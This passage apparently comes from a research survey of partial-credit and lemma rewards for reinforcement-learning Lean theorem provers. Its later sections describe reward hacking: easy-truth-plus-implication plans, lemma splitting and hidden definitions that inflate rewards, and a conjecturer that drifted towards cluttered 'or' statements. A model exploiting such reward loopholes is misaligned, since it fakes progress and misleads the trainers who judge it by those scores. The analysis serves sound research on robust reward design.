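Most of the improvement came from theorems of low to medium difficulty, whose human proofs were at most two levels deep. On deeper theorems, all the models did badly and the improvement was not significant. The experiment therefore does not show the main benefit expected of lemma credit, which is help with hard theorems, though a stronger model might have found better lemmas.

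The comparisons also do not show how much of the gain came from partial credit. The gain could have come from rewarding lemmas proved in failed attempts, or from practising on a wider range of statements. These explanations are hard to separate in this design because every proved lemma becomes its own training example. Measuring the effect of partial credit would require a model that proposes lemmas in the same way but trains only on those from finished proofs.

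### Lemmas as training problems

Ren and colleagues use one model to find the lemmas and another to prove them. DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, writes a plan in ordinary language and a Lean proof sketch. Because general-purpose models are poor at writing complete Lean proofs, the researchers give the gaps in the sketch to a specialised prover with 7 billion parameters. If the prover fills every gap, a program joins the pieces into a complete proof of the theorem.

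Ren and colleagues selected theorems that the small prover had failed to prove whole but whose subgoals it had all proved. They attached DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to the complete proof of each theorem, which gave them hundreds of examples. They trained a new model on these examples to plan and prove in a single output, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

Each separate subgoal becomes a practice problem, both with and without the earlier subgoals as hypotheses. An independent summary, *deepseek prover v2 overview*, points out that the paper has no evidence isolating the benefit of adding them.

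The prover practises on these problems through expert iteration. In each round, the current best prover attempts the problems that are still unsolved, and every proof that Lean accepts is added to the supervised training data for the next round. Dong and colleagues observe that this amounts to giving each correct proof a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. The prover can therefore learn from proving a subgoal of a theorem it cannot yet prove, but it gets no credit for progress on the theorem itself.

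Ren and colleagues did add one reward for lemmas. During reinforcement learning, the model often wrote proofs whose structure differed from the lemmas it had planned. Early in training, they penalised this mismatch, requiring the final proof to contain every planned `have` statement. They write that this "consistency reward" improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps, but their main results do not include a run without it.

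The consistency reward gives a proof credit for following the plan, not for proving lemmas, so it can reward the model for following a bad plan. Limiting it to the early steps reduces that risk, since the outcome reward is still the main reward throughout.

The results are better evidence for using lemmas in search than for using them as training problems. During training, DeepSeek-V3's sketches and the small prover together solved 220 of the 244 problems in the validation half of miniF2F. The finished model, with 671 billion parameters, solved only two of the other 24, with 8,192 attempts at each. Splitting a theorem into lemmas can evidently make up for a large difference in model size, though the small prover tried these problems over many rounds.

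The finished model's score on the test half reflects the combined effect of the subgoal problems, the model's very large size, additional problems from other sources, and DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning. The main results don't include a version trained without subgoal problems, so they don't show how much those problems contributed.

Ren and colleagues do compare two modes of the finished model, one that reasons before writing the proof and one that writes Lean code straight away. With 32 attempts, the reasoning mode proved 82.4% of the test problems and the direct mode 73.8%. They attribute some of the benefit to reasoning that breaks a problem into steps. But the reasoning mode also writes about nine times as much text and had extra training, so this comparison does not measure what lemmas add. (Their results on the Putnam university competition need separate treatment, because Lean accepted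 some false proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2.)

Other provers generate easier problems without splitting the target theorem. *Goedel-Prover-V2* describes a prover that creates new problems of increasing difficulty when practice on human-written ones stops improving it. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 84.6% on miniF2F with 32 attempts, slightly above the much larger model of Ren and colleagues. It also learned to correct its own errors using Lean's messages, so the new problems explain only part of this result.

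In *CompassPlay* (2026), one copy of a prover invents conjectures and another copy tries to prove them, with the aim of eventually proving 3,323 target theorems. Each conjecture starts from a target that the prover has already solved. CompassPlay compares the direction in which practising on the conjecture would change the prover with the direction in which training on the target's verified proof would change it. The inventing copy gets a higher reward the more closely the two directions agree. Rewarding it when the other copy often fails would favour hard conjectures, whether or not they are relevant.

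The method it adapts, *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), instead starts from targets that the prover has not solved. Both approaches use conjectures as practice problems. Lean can verify a conjecture's proof, but a conjecture need not be a step towards any target, so its proof is not partial credit for one. The CompassPlay experiments ran each method only once, so small differences between them are hard to interpret.

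### Learning to choose the lemmas

Getting useful lemmas from a model can be difficult. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, a project at the Chinese company Kuaishou, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) prompted a model for subgoals and "observed consistently low success rates". They give no figures, so their result is hard to compare with the success Ren and colleagues had with DeepSeek-V3, but it does show that asking a model to split a theorem is not enough by itself. Ji and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might teach the skill better.

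Ji and colleagues started from two existing provers and kept only training problems that each prover solved between one and four times in eight attempts. This left 3,800 problems for the weaker prover but only 1,700 for the stronger one, the small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the weaker prover's score on miniF2F from 63.1% to 65.5%, while the stronger one stayed at 75.6%. Ji and colleagues think that a shortage of usable problems limits what strong provers can gain from their method. For problems that a prover fails in all eight attempts, they propose giving it some subgoals or part of a proof as a hint, but they had not tested this.

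*Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, describes a model that wrote and proved lemmas during reinforcement learning. The paper reports that the model learned to decompose proofs successfully, and that working through lemmas overcame plateaus, or periods of training when a prover stops improving.

This is plausible, because a prover that has stopped improving may have few problems left that it solves only some of the time, and some of the new lemmas will be neither too easy nor too hard. The paper similarly describes the lemmas as training data that the model generates as it trains, and adds that a wider range of statements encourages exploration.

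If that explanation is right, the escape from plateaus is evidence that lemmas are useful as training problems. It would support partial credit only if rewarding lemmas from failed theorems worked better than posing the same lemmas as separate problems. According to the abstract, the method also uses samples more efficiently and scales better than whole-proof generation, and it gets strong results with a 7-billion-parameter model. Some of this advantage may come from using lemmas to aid search at test time. The abstract doesn't quantify the advantage, so we can infer little from it about how much lemmas help.

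In *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (2026), a model splits a mathematics problem written in ordinary language into subproblems, solves them in turn and then answers the original question. The model invents the subproblems, so they have no answer key, and the researchers reward only the final answer. They argue that this still teaches the model to solve the subproblems, because correct intermediate answers make a correct final answer more likely. But if every final answer is wrong, correct work on the subproblems earns nothing. Lean can check a lemma without an answer key, so a formal prover could earn a reward for proving lemmas even when every attempt at the full proof fails.

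Some recent systems reward the plan instead of the lemmas. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) rewards proof sketches partly on a natural-language judgement of their lemmas, without requiring formal proofs of them. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) estimates how useful a plan is for a given theorem by running several separate proof searches with it in Lean. The estimate combines the fraction of searches that find a proof with the average length of the proofs.

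This is close to Setlur and colleagues' measure of progress, and it likewise needs many searches for each plan. If no search finds a proof, the success ratio is 0 whether the plan is nearly useful or worthless. Proved lemmas could distinguish those two plans, at the risk of rewarding lemmas that do not matter.

### Lemmas as a search aid

Many proof-search programs use rewards without training a model, so the word "reward" can be misleading. *Bourbaki* (2025) describes a Lean prover that can set itself goals during a search by writing `have` statements. The prover gets a reward of 1 for proving a goal, including one it set itself that the theorem may not need. These rewards help the search program choose which partial proofs to continue, but they don't change the model's parameters.

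*IneqAgent* (2026), which proves inequalities in Lean, guides its search with an AI judge. The judge compares a partial proof with the previous version and scores the progress from 0 to 1, with 0.25 for a small credible step and 0.5 for a substantial one. Its instructions are to use Lean's output and not to reward longer text, cosmetic edits or the removal of `sorry` without a valid proof. The judge can still be wrong. During search, a wrong score mainly wastes time, because a finished proof must still pass Lean's check, but during training the model would learn from the wrong score.

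Splitting a task can help a model considerably without further training. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) compared two ways of using a fixed model to prove in Lean that computer programs behave correctly. On a pilot set of tasks, the model passed 46.2% when it repaired its own proofs directly, and 69.2% when used in a system that split tasks into subgoals and also revised failed proofs. On a larger set, this approach solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks. Some of the gain comes from the reviser, because the two methods differed in more than the splitting. None of these results are evidence for lemma credit, because no training took place.

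Search can also benefit from lemmas proved for other theorems. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that LEGO-Prover almost never reused the lemmas in its library. *DreamProver* (2026) reports much more reuse. The system collects lemmas while working on training theorems, then groups related ones so it can store more general versions. On average, 58% of the lemmas it collected appeared in proofs of test theorems, and they contributed to 71% of the test theorems it proved.

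The difference is most likely due to the grouping and the choice of theorems. DreamProver's figures come from benchmarks that each cover a single mathematical domain, where the same lemma has more chances to be useful. They show that a prover can reuse its own lemmas, which strengthens the case for valuing a lemma beyond the theorem that prompted it. The prover might still have succeeded without those lemmas, since a proof can cite a lemma that is convenient but not necessary.

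Better search can improve training indirectly. Ren and colleagues turned proofs assembled from subgoals into training examples, and *Aristotle* (2025) trains its prover on proofs found by search, after filtering out trivial ones. Lemmas then help the model learn from theorems it could not prove in one piece. But Ren and colleagues' method can assemble a proof only once every gap in the sketch has been proved, so a theorem with three proved lemmas and one missing adds no finished proof to the training data.

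## Rewards for single proof steps and for unproved plans

With lemma credit, an attempt still earns nothing if every lemma in the plan is too hard for the prover, just as it would with an outcome reward. Researchers have tried two rewards that can be given earlier. One scores each tactic in a proof, even when the proof as a whole fails. The other scores the model's plan before the prover attempts any of its lemmas.

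### Rewarding single tactics

Lean's output includes more than a verdict on the whole proof. It also records which tactics ran without error and where the errors occurred. Kim and Yun turn this record into a reward for each tactic:

- 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof
- −0.05 if the proof fails and the tactic comes before the first error
- −0.1 if the proof fails and the tactic causes the first error or comes after it

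Everything after the first error counts as failed, whatever Lean reports about it. Kim and Yun call this first-error propagation. They reason that a language model writes from left to right, so anything after an error builds on a broken proof. The rule is sometimes too harsh. In the earlier proof that r ≤ 3, the second lemma does not depend on the first. If the model gets the first wrong, a correct proof of the second still counts as failed, whereas lemma credit would reward it. But scores fell by 0.7 to 1.2 points when Kim and Yun dropped the rule.

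They then add two advantages together. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a proof gets the usual GRPO advantage from the proof's outcome. The first token of each tactic also gets

tactic advantage = tactic reward − average outcome of the group.

The first token is usually the tactic's name, such as `have` or `apply`, so it determines the kind of step. Kim and Yun got lower scores when they spread the tactic advantage over all the tokens or moved it to the last one.

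They used groups of four attempts. The total advantage on a tactic's first token then works out as follows:

| Tactic | One of four attempts succeeds | All four fail |
|---|---|---|
| In the successful proof | 1.73 + 0.75 = 2.48 | (none) |
| In a failed proof, before the first error | −0.58 − 0.30 = −0.88 | 0 − 0.05 = −0.05 |
| In a failed proof, at or after the first error | −0.58 − 0.35 = −0.93 | 0 − 0.10 = −0.10 |

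The reason to use such a reward is that the model can still learn from a group in which every attempt fails, as the last column shows. It learns only a limited amount, because every number in that column is negative. The update discourages everything the model tried, and discourages the tactics from the first error onwards twice as strongly. One benefit is that the model can't collect reward by adding easy steps to a failed proof.

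Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter provers, STP-Lean and a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, on 10,000 examples. They tested the provers on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate-level theorems. The table gives the percentage of theorems proved, with standard deviations.

| Prover and test | Attempts | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward only | Outcome and tactic rewards |
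|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, miniF2F | 32 | 55.9 ± 0.2 | 55.7 ± 1.0 | 57.1 ± 0.8 |
| STP-Lean, miniF2F | 64 | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 59.2 ± 0.5 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 32 | 17.2 ± 0.0 | 17.4 ± 0.6 | 18.6 ± 0.3 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 64 | 19.1 ± 0.4 | 19.0 ± 0.3 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| DeepSeek, miniF2F | 32 | 54.9 ± 0.7 | 55.3 ± 0.4 | 56.3 ± 0.6 |
| DeepSeek, miniF2F | 64 | 57.2 ± 0.2 | 57.4 ± 0.4 | 57.8 ± 0.4 |
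| DeepSeek, ProofNet | 32 | 16.8 ± 0.3 | 16.8 ± 0.8 | 17.6 ± 0.8 |
| DeepSeek, ProofNet | 64 | 17.7 ± 0.0 | 17.6 ± 0.8 | 18.5 ± 0.3 |

Tactic rewards never did worse than the outcome reward alone, and on average they added about 0.9 points. The largest gain, 1.4 points on miniF2F, is three or four problems out of 244. Several gains are no larger than the error bars, which seem to come from repeated tests of one trained model. If so, the error bars leave out the variation between training runs.

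The small groups probably helped the method too. If a model proves a theorem one time in ten, all the attempts in a group of four fail 66% of the time, compared with 3.4% for a group of 32. A trainer who uses larger groups therefore needs a reward for failed proofs less.

In one control run, every tactic in a failed proof got the same penalty of −0.1, regardless of where Lean located the error. STP-Lean still proved 57.7% ± 0.2 of miniF2F with 32 attempts and 58.7% ± 0.8 with 64, about as many as with the full method. Most of the gain on miniF2F therefore seems to come from something other than Lean's labels, perhaps from the extra weight on the first token of each tactic. The labels may matter more on ProofNet, where the uniform penalty lowered the score by about a point.

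When STP-Lean was trained on tactic rewards alone, it proved 56.8% ± 0.6 of miniF2F with 64 attempts, about the same as before reinforcement learning.

Kim and Yun also describe a failure on a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to show that if a function f from integers to integers satisfies f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b, then f is either always 0 or of the form f(z) = 2z + c. The model substituted all nine pairs of values from 0, 1 and 2 for a and b, simplified the results, and called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic. `omega` failed because the goal was about an unknown function at every integer. Lean had accepted all the earlier steps, so they got the lighter penalty, even though the nine special cases had brought the proof no closer to completion.

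This is also a problem for the theory behind the method. When Kim and Yun compare their rewards to the chance of finishing the proof, they assume that this chance never falls as long as the steps contain no errors, but an accepted step can lead to a dead end.

Kim and Yun decline to claim an optimality guarantee, and the theorem about potential-based shaping cannot provide one. A potential depends only on the current state, but here the same opening earns 1 per tactic if the rest of the proof succeeds and −0.05 per tactic if it fails.

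### Scoring a plan before proving its lemmas

*Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rewards plans for verifying computer programs. Each task consists of a program, a condition on its input and a condition on its output. The theorem to prove is that if the input meets its condition, the output meets its condition too. In the paper's running example, the input is a list in which one number appears once and every other number appears twice, and the program should return the number that appears once, which is 7 for the list 4, 7, 4.

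The model writes several lemmas without proofs, together with a proof of the theorem that uses them. The plan must then pass two checks.

In the reconstruction check, Lean tests whether the lemmas together imply the theorem. Li and colleagues also require the proof to cite every lemma, so the model can't list extra facts. On their three test sets, Lean rejected between 45% and 59% of the plans at this stage.

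A plan can pass that check with a false lemma. For example, a model could propose the lemma that some list is empty and has length greater than 0, and derive any theorem from it. The second check tests each lemma on up to 1,000 random inputs and rejects the whole plan if it finds a counterexample. Between 32% and 46% of search runs contained at least one lemma that failed this test.

A plan that passes both checks earns more the smaller its lemmas are. The size d of a statement is the number of operators in it, both logical ones such as "and" and "for all" and computational ones such as addition or taking the length of a list. For a theorem G with lemmas L₁ to Lₖ, the decomposition score is

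S = v × r, with r = max(1 − D / d(G), 0).

Here v is 1 if the plan passes both checks and 0 otherwise. D combines the sizes of the lemmas into one number:

D = T × log(exp(d(L₁)/T) + … + exp(d(Lₖ)/T)).

This is a smoothed version of the size of the largest lemma, and T sets the amount of smoothing. The theorem in the running example has size 18. One plan splits it into a lemma of size 7, about the number that appears once, and a lemma of size 8, about the numbers that appear twice. With T = 1,

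D = log(e⁷ + e⁸) ≈ 8.31 and S = 1 − 8.31/18 ≈ 0.54.

The largest lemma affects the score most, which makes sense because a plan fails if even one of its lemmas is too hard. If the plan instead had lemmas of sizes 1 and 17, its score would be only about 0.06. The earlier plan that split Goldbach's conjecture at 100 correctly scores 0, because each part takes at least as many operators to state as the conjecture itself.

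Li and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate larger commercial models, using 281,000 plans and 151,000 proofs of lemmas. They then used GRPO with S as the reward for plans. During this stage, the model still learned to prove lemmas by imitation, so it received no reward for proving one. Because S is continuous, two plans that both pass the checks can get different rewards, so GRPO can still compare them. But if every plan in a group fails the checks, every score is 0 and the trainer discards the group.

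The finished system proved 62.0% of 427 tasks, while the best existing prover managed 23.8%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. Their system ran a long search on each task, with many rounds of planning and repair, while most of the other models made 128 independent attempts. Random testing also found counterexamples to 47 of the 427 theorems, which no prover could have proved because the programs did not meet their specifications.

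Results on Verina, the largest of the three test sets (189 tasks), help show how much of the 62.0% is due to the reward for plans.

| System | Verina tasks proved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, writing whole proofs | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro writing plans, Gemini 3 Flash proving the lemmas | 54.4% |
| The 8-billion-parameter model after supervised training | 66.1% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 68.8% |

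Most of the gain comes from splitting the task and searching, so the headline result is good evidence for those methods but weak evidence for rewarding a model for unproved plans. An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, went from 20.1% to 44.9% with the same search procedure and no further training. Supervised training let a small model do better than much larger ones. Reinforcement learning then added between 1.1 and 3.2 points, depending on how many searches the model could run, and in the table it accounts for about five tasks. Li and colleagues had the resources for only one reinforcement learning run, so even this small gain is uncertain.

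### What an accepted step or plan establishes

Lean accepts a tactic if it is a logically valid step, even if it brings the proof no closer to completion, as happened with the nine substitutions in the olympiad problem.

An accepted plan establishes something more useful, because the theorem will follow if somebody proves the lemmas. In one respect this is better than a proved lemma, which may have nothing to do with the theorem. But the lemmas in a plan may be false in ways the tests missed, and one of them may be as hard as the theorem. Counting operators is a rough guard against this, since a short statement can be very hard to prove. Fermat's last theorem takes roughly as many operators to state as the little theorem about lists. A plan for a longer theorem could therefore include it as a lemma and still score well. (A model can also reduce the count without making anything easier, as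 the next section explains.)

Li and colleagues offer evidence that the count tracks difficulty in their domain. They used an early version of the score, not yet divided by the size of the theorem, to compare Verina tasks their system proved with those it did not. In a random pair of one proved and one unproved task, the proved one has the simpler plan about 90% of the time. This may partly reflect the theorems themselves, because a simple theorem tends to have small lemmas however one splits it. A better test would take several plans for the same theorem and check whether the higher-scoring ones lead to more proofs.

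The measure fails outside program verification. Li and colleagues applied it to theorems that people had already split into lemmas. It gave a positive reduction in size for 9 of 14 theorems about program correctness, but zero for all 10 theorems from Mathlib, including Lagrange's theorem about finite groups.

A likely reason is that a program's specification spells out several properties of the output, and a lemma can address one of them at a time. A theorem in pure mathematics is often short because its definitions contain most of the content, which the lemmas have to make explicit. On Mathlib, this reward would have been zero for all ten of those human decompositions. Li and colleagues therefore say that it is not a general measure for mathematics.

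### Looking for counterexamples

The random tests have a similar limitation. They build on Plausible, a Lean library for testing statements. According to the library's documentation page *Testable Class*, Lean must be able to generate random values for the variables and compute whether the claim holds for them. The claim that i ≤ j for all natural numbers i and j meets both requirements. Reservoir's *Plausible*, the library's page in Lean's package registry, gives the example of a false claim that any two arrays of the same size are equal, which the library refutes with an array containing only 0 and another containing only 1.

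A test can end in three ways. If the library finds a counterexample, it also supplies a Lean proof that the claim is false, so there are no false alarms. If it cannot generate suitable values, for instance because random inputs almost never satisfy the hypotheses, it gives up. Otherwise it reports success, which usually means only that it found no counterexample among the values it tried. For example, the statement that no natural number equals 1,000,003 is false, but a test on small random numbers would report success.

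Programs suit this kind of testing because they take inputs such as numbers and lists, and a computer can often evaluate the specification on a given input. Much of mathematics cannot be tested this way. For example, a program cannot test the theorem that every continuous function on a closed interval is bounded by checking every point of the interval to decide whether an arbitrary function is continuous or bounded. Even the example about r ≤ 3 is testable only because r and s are rational, since no general procedure can decide which of two arbitrary real numbers is larger.

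For abstract statements, an AI model can look for the counterexample instead. *Seed-Prover 1.5* does this when it trains a model to write proof sketches. A prover working in ordinary language examines each lemma in a sketch. The sketch earns +1 if the prover judges none of the lemmas false, there are at least three of them, the sketch passes Lean's check, and an AI judge scores its quality at 0.7 or higher. Otherwise it earns −1. The judge considers, among other things, whether the lemmas are easier than the theorem. This method works in any branch of mathematics, but the reward again depends on graders that make mistakes.

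Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, keep the machine check by training one model to propose a counterexample and another to prove in Lean that it works. If the proof succeeds, the lemma is certainly false, but a lemma the models don't refute may well be false too, because they miss many counterexamples. Given 3,000 doubtful statements taken from the steps of another system's proofs, the models refuted 213 with one attempt each and 295 with nine. Nobody knows how many of the 3,000 were false, so the share they missed is unclear.

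Their training method is a small test of machine-checked partial credit. They take a proved theorem, drop one hypothesis, and ask for a counterexample to what remains. If we drop s + r ≤ 3 from the example about r ≤ 3, then r = 4 and s = 1 is a counterexample. Any counterexample must violate the dropped hypothesis, or the original theorem would apply to it. So the researchers gave a reward of 0.8 for a proof of the full counterexample and 0.2 for a proof that something violates the dropped hypothesis. On 3,000 held-out problems, the models solved about 49% at the first attempt with both rewards and 43% with the reward for the full counterexample alone. With nine attempts, they solved 54% and 47%. The researchers give no error bars, but the gains are larger than those from tactic rewards.

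A model can earn the smaller reward, 0.2, even if its proposed counterexample is wrong. It is supposed to show that this counterexample violates the dropped hypothesis, but Lean checks only that some values do. For example, the model can propose a wrong counterexample and then prove that r = 0 and s = 4 violate s + r ≤ 3. The researchers report that their prover often ignored the proposed counterexample, which made the rewards inaccurate.

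## Trivial lemmas and theorems restated as lemmas

In the counterexample experiment, a model could earn the smaller reward with a correct proof unrelated to its proposed counterexample. Rewards for lemmas have the same weakness. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, and a reconstruction check that the theorem follows from the lemmas, but a plan can pass both checks without making the theorem any easier to prove.

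### True lemmas that make no progress

A lemma is trivial for a given prover and library if the prover can use the library to prove it in nearly every attempt. Lagrange's theorem about finite groups takes one line to prove in Lean with Mathlib, because the proof can cite the library, but takes real work without it. A lemma can also become trivial during training as the prover improves.

Triviality is different from three other faults. An irrelevant lemma plays no part in the argument. A redundant lemma follows at once from the library or from other lemmas in the plan. A goal-equivalent lemma is the theorem in another form, so that a short argument leads from the lemma to the theorem and another short argument leads back. (The arguments have to be short because any two true statements are equivalent in the strict logical sense.) Goldbach's conjecture gives an example of each:

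| Fault | Lemma in a plan to prove Goldbach's conjecture |
|---|---|
| Trivial | 4 is the sum of two primes |
| Irrelevant | There are infinitely many primes |
| Redundant | Every even number from 4 to 50 is the sum of two primes, in a plan that already covers the numbers up to 100 |
| Goal-equivalent | Every whole number above 5 is the sum of three primes |

The lemma that every integer above 5 is the sum of three primes is equivalent to the goal, Goldbach's conjecture, though it doesn't look like a copy of it. If the conjecture is true, subtracting 2 from an even number above 5, or 3 from an odd one, leaves an even number that is the sum of two primes, so the original number is the sum of three. Conversely, if the lemma is true, adding 2 to any even number above 2 gives an even number that is the sum of three primes. One of them must be 2, because three odd numbers have an odd sum, so the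 other two add up to the original number.

Every full proof contains trivial steps. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture, for example, has to cover the case 4 = 2 + 2. The mistake is to reward that step as if it were a large part of the proof. Restating the theorem can also help if the new form is easier for the prover.

### An easy truth and an implication

One construction produces a worthless plan for any theorem G. Pick any easy truth A, and propose two lemmas: A, and "if A, then G". For Goldbach's conjecture, with 2 + 2 = 4 as the easy truth, the plan looks like this in Lean:

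```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := by
  have easy : 2 + 2 = 4 := by norm_num
  have rest : 2 + 2 = 4 → ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := by sorry
  exact rest easy
```

The last line is valid, so the plan passes a reconstruction check. That line cites both lemmas, so the plan also passes a test that deletes each lemma in turn. Yet `rest` is as hard as the conjecture. Anyone who proves `rest` can prove the conjecture in one more step, and any proof of the conjecture also proves `rest`, because the hypothesis that 2 + 2 = 4 doesn't have to be used.

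A trainer who gives a reward of 0.1 per proved lemma therefore gives 0.1 for no progress. The model can repeat the trick with easy truths A₁ to Aₖ and the implication "if A₁ and … and Aₖ, then G", and receive 0.1 × k. A relevance check might catch the five easy lemmas in the earlier example, but it would not prevent this trick, because every lemma here is relevant in the sense that the check can test.

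Capping the total reward doesn't help much. Suppose the trainer divides a fixed reward equally among the lemmas of a plan. A model that proposes 49 easy lemmas and one implication can collect 98% of the reward by proving the easy ones, without starting on the theorem.

A model can also split a genuine lemma into many smaller ones. For example, it can split the statement that every even number from 4 to 100 is the sum of two primes into 49 lemmas, one for each number. It can split any lemma L in two by picking a condition P and proposing "if P, then L" and "if not P, then L". A proof of L proves both, and the plan needs both to recover L. Splitting on five conditions gives 32 lemmas, which earn 3.2 in total at 0.1 each, while the finished theorem earns 1.

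The plan above gets a zero under Li and colleagues' decomposition score, because "if A, then G" contains every operator in G and at least one more. Dong and colleagues filter out lemmas that directly imply the theorem, but whether their filter catches this construction depends on how much it can prove by itself. It should catch the construction when A is 2 + 2 = 4, but it may miss it when A is too hard for the filter to prove and still easy for the model.

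Their rule for weighting plans is a better defence, because it gives this plan a weight no higher than the estimated chance of proving "if A, then G". That chance should be about the same as the chance of proving G. But a model supplies the estimates, and it may fail to detect that "if A, then G" is essentially G restated.

### Hiding size in a definition

Measures of a lemma's worth are meant to improve on giving every lemma the same reward. The operator count behind the decomposition score detects lemmas that are as long as the theorem, but a model could easily game it if a plan could introduce its own definitions. For example, the model could define `SumOfTwoPrimes n` to mean that n is the sum of two primes, then state Goldbach's conjecture using that term in place of two primality conditions, two "and"s, an addition and an equation. This would lower the count without making the lemma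 any easier to prove.

This argument is based on the definition of the measure. Li and colleagues do not report a model that did this, but their count leaves room for it. In their running example, `filterlist`, a helper function with its own recursive definition, counts as a single operator.

Banning new definitions would exclude proofs that need one. A trainer could instead expand every definition before counting, but then a short claim about real numbers would include the whole construction of the real numbers. Li and colleagues list syntactic counting among their method's limitations.

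### Paying for difficulty

The obvious way to avoid rewarding trivial lemmas is to reward hard ones more. If a prover proves a lemma in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward might be 1 − s, or 0 if it never proves the lemma. The statement 2 + 2 = 4 then earns 0, and so does "if A, then G" when G is too hard for the prover.

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), which has the same first author as the earlier Isabelle experiment, used this idea to generate practice problems. Dong and Ma argue that lemmas taken from failed proofs are probably easier than the theorems in the dataset, so the dataset's difficulty still limits what a prover can learn from them. In their system, one model is both conjecturer and prover. It sees a proved theorem and a lemma from the proof, writes a new statement, and then tries many times to prove it.

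The conjecturer then trains on its own best conjectures, which have to pass several tests:

- The prover must succeed at least once, but in no more than a quarter of its attempts.
- The proof must use the lemma that the conjecturer was given.
- The conjecture must not be long with a short proof. Dong and Ma divide the length of the shortest proof by the length of the statement and drop the lowest 20%, to discourage statements that are hard only because they are complicated.

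They also give more weight to conjectures that resemble the theorems still unproved, so that the conjecturer doesn't settle on a single topic. The prover also filters out trivial statements, by ignoring proofs of any statement it proves at least half the time.

With this method, the system proved 28.5% of the roughly 89,000 statements in LeanWorkbook, compared with a previous best of 13.2%. In a similar experiment with Isabelle, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unproved theorems succeeded at one stage of training, but the prover proved at least 47% of the conjectures. So barely provable statements relieve the shortage of reward, although here they are practice problems rather than partial credit.

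The length filter always removes the worst fifth of the remaining conjectures, so in principle, if they all become more convoluted together, four fifths of them still survive.

A Stanford group that includes Dong and Ma later found such a drift in much longer training runs, reported in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They started from 3,323 Lean problems and used copies of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover as conjecturer and prover. For each unsolved problem, the conjecturer had to write a simpler lemma that would help prove it. The prover made eight attempts at each lemma. The conjecturer's reward was zero if all eight failed or if the lemma was among the easiest 30%, and 1 − s otherwise.

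When this was the only reward, the conjecturer learned to write lemmas with long conclusions joined by "or". A made-up example is "r ≤ 3, or s² = 7, or rs > 40". More than 80% of its lemmas eventually had such a conclusion, compared with less than 10% of the original problems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the original length. One likely reason is that an "or" statement is true if any part is true, so the conjecturer can add clutter that confuses the prover with little risk of making the statement false.

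The researchers' remedy was a third copy of the model, the Guide, which graded each lemma with

guide score = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)).

Relevance runs from 0 to 5, with low scores for trivial lemmas and 0 for a copy of the target. Complexity runs from 0 to 4, and a 3 or 4 makes the whole grade 0. Redundancy is 1 if the lemma has unnecessary hypotheses. The conjecturer's reward is the guide score times the difficulty reward.

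Neither part would be enough alone. A neat copy of the target gets 0 for relevance but has a guide score of 3 out of 8. It earns nothing only because the prover cannot prove it. An unrelated lemma of moderate difficulty gets 1 for relevance but can reach 4 out of 8 if its conclusion is simple and it has no unnecessary hypotheses.

With the Guide, the conjectures stayed about as short and simple as the original problems, but the gain in theorems proved was small. From fitted curves, the researchers estimate that training would eventually solve 67.1% of the problems with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and they advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. The drift was obvious in the statements but apparently did little damage. The researchers had also adjusted the Guide's instructions to mark down flaws they saw in an earlier run, so its success is better evidence that one can patch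 a known trick than that the Guide would stop tricks nobody has noticed.

Another comparison is stronger evidence against using difficulty to measure progress. When the conjecturer was not shown the unsolved problems and was rewarded only for difficulty, it still generated plenty of suitably hard statements, but training on them gave no improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning on the original problems.

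Relevant lemmas did help with hard theorems. The full method solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that the reinforcement learning baseline had never solved. This comparison slightly favors the full method, which made about 8 million attempts in total, while the baseline made 4 million.

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out that existing theory about self-play mostly covers games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, while a conjecturer and a prover cooperate. This may be part of the problem, because a reward for difficulty doesn't penalize a pointless conjecture the way a chess opponent punishes a pointless move.

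### Novelty and use

Rewarding only new lemmas stops a model from earning reward twice for the same one. Dong and colleagues consider their Isabelle model's rewordings of known facts useful as extra training data but no real help with new theorems. Converting statements to a standard form before checking whether they are new would catch simple rewordings.

No novelty check can stop a model from writing 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 3 = 5, and so on forever, because each statement is new. The implication "if A, then G" is also new. Novelty is more useful as a second condition. One version of *CompassPlay* multiplies a conjecture's novelty by a measure of whether it is good practice for a target, so a new but useless conjecture still earns little.

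Another option is to reward a lemma only when the final proof uses it. This excludes irrelevant lemmas, but the easy truth and the implication are still rewarded, as are all 32 pieces of a split lemma. It also gives no reward until the prover proves the theorem, so on its own it can't help with theorems the prover never finishes.

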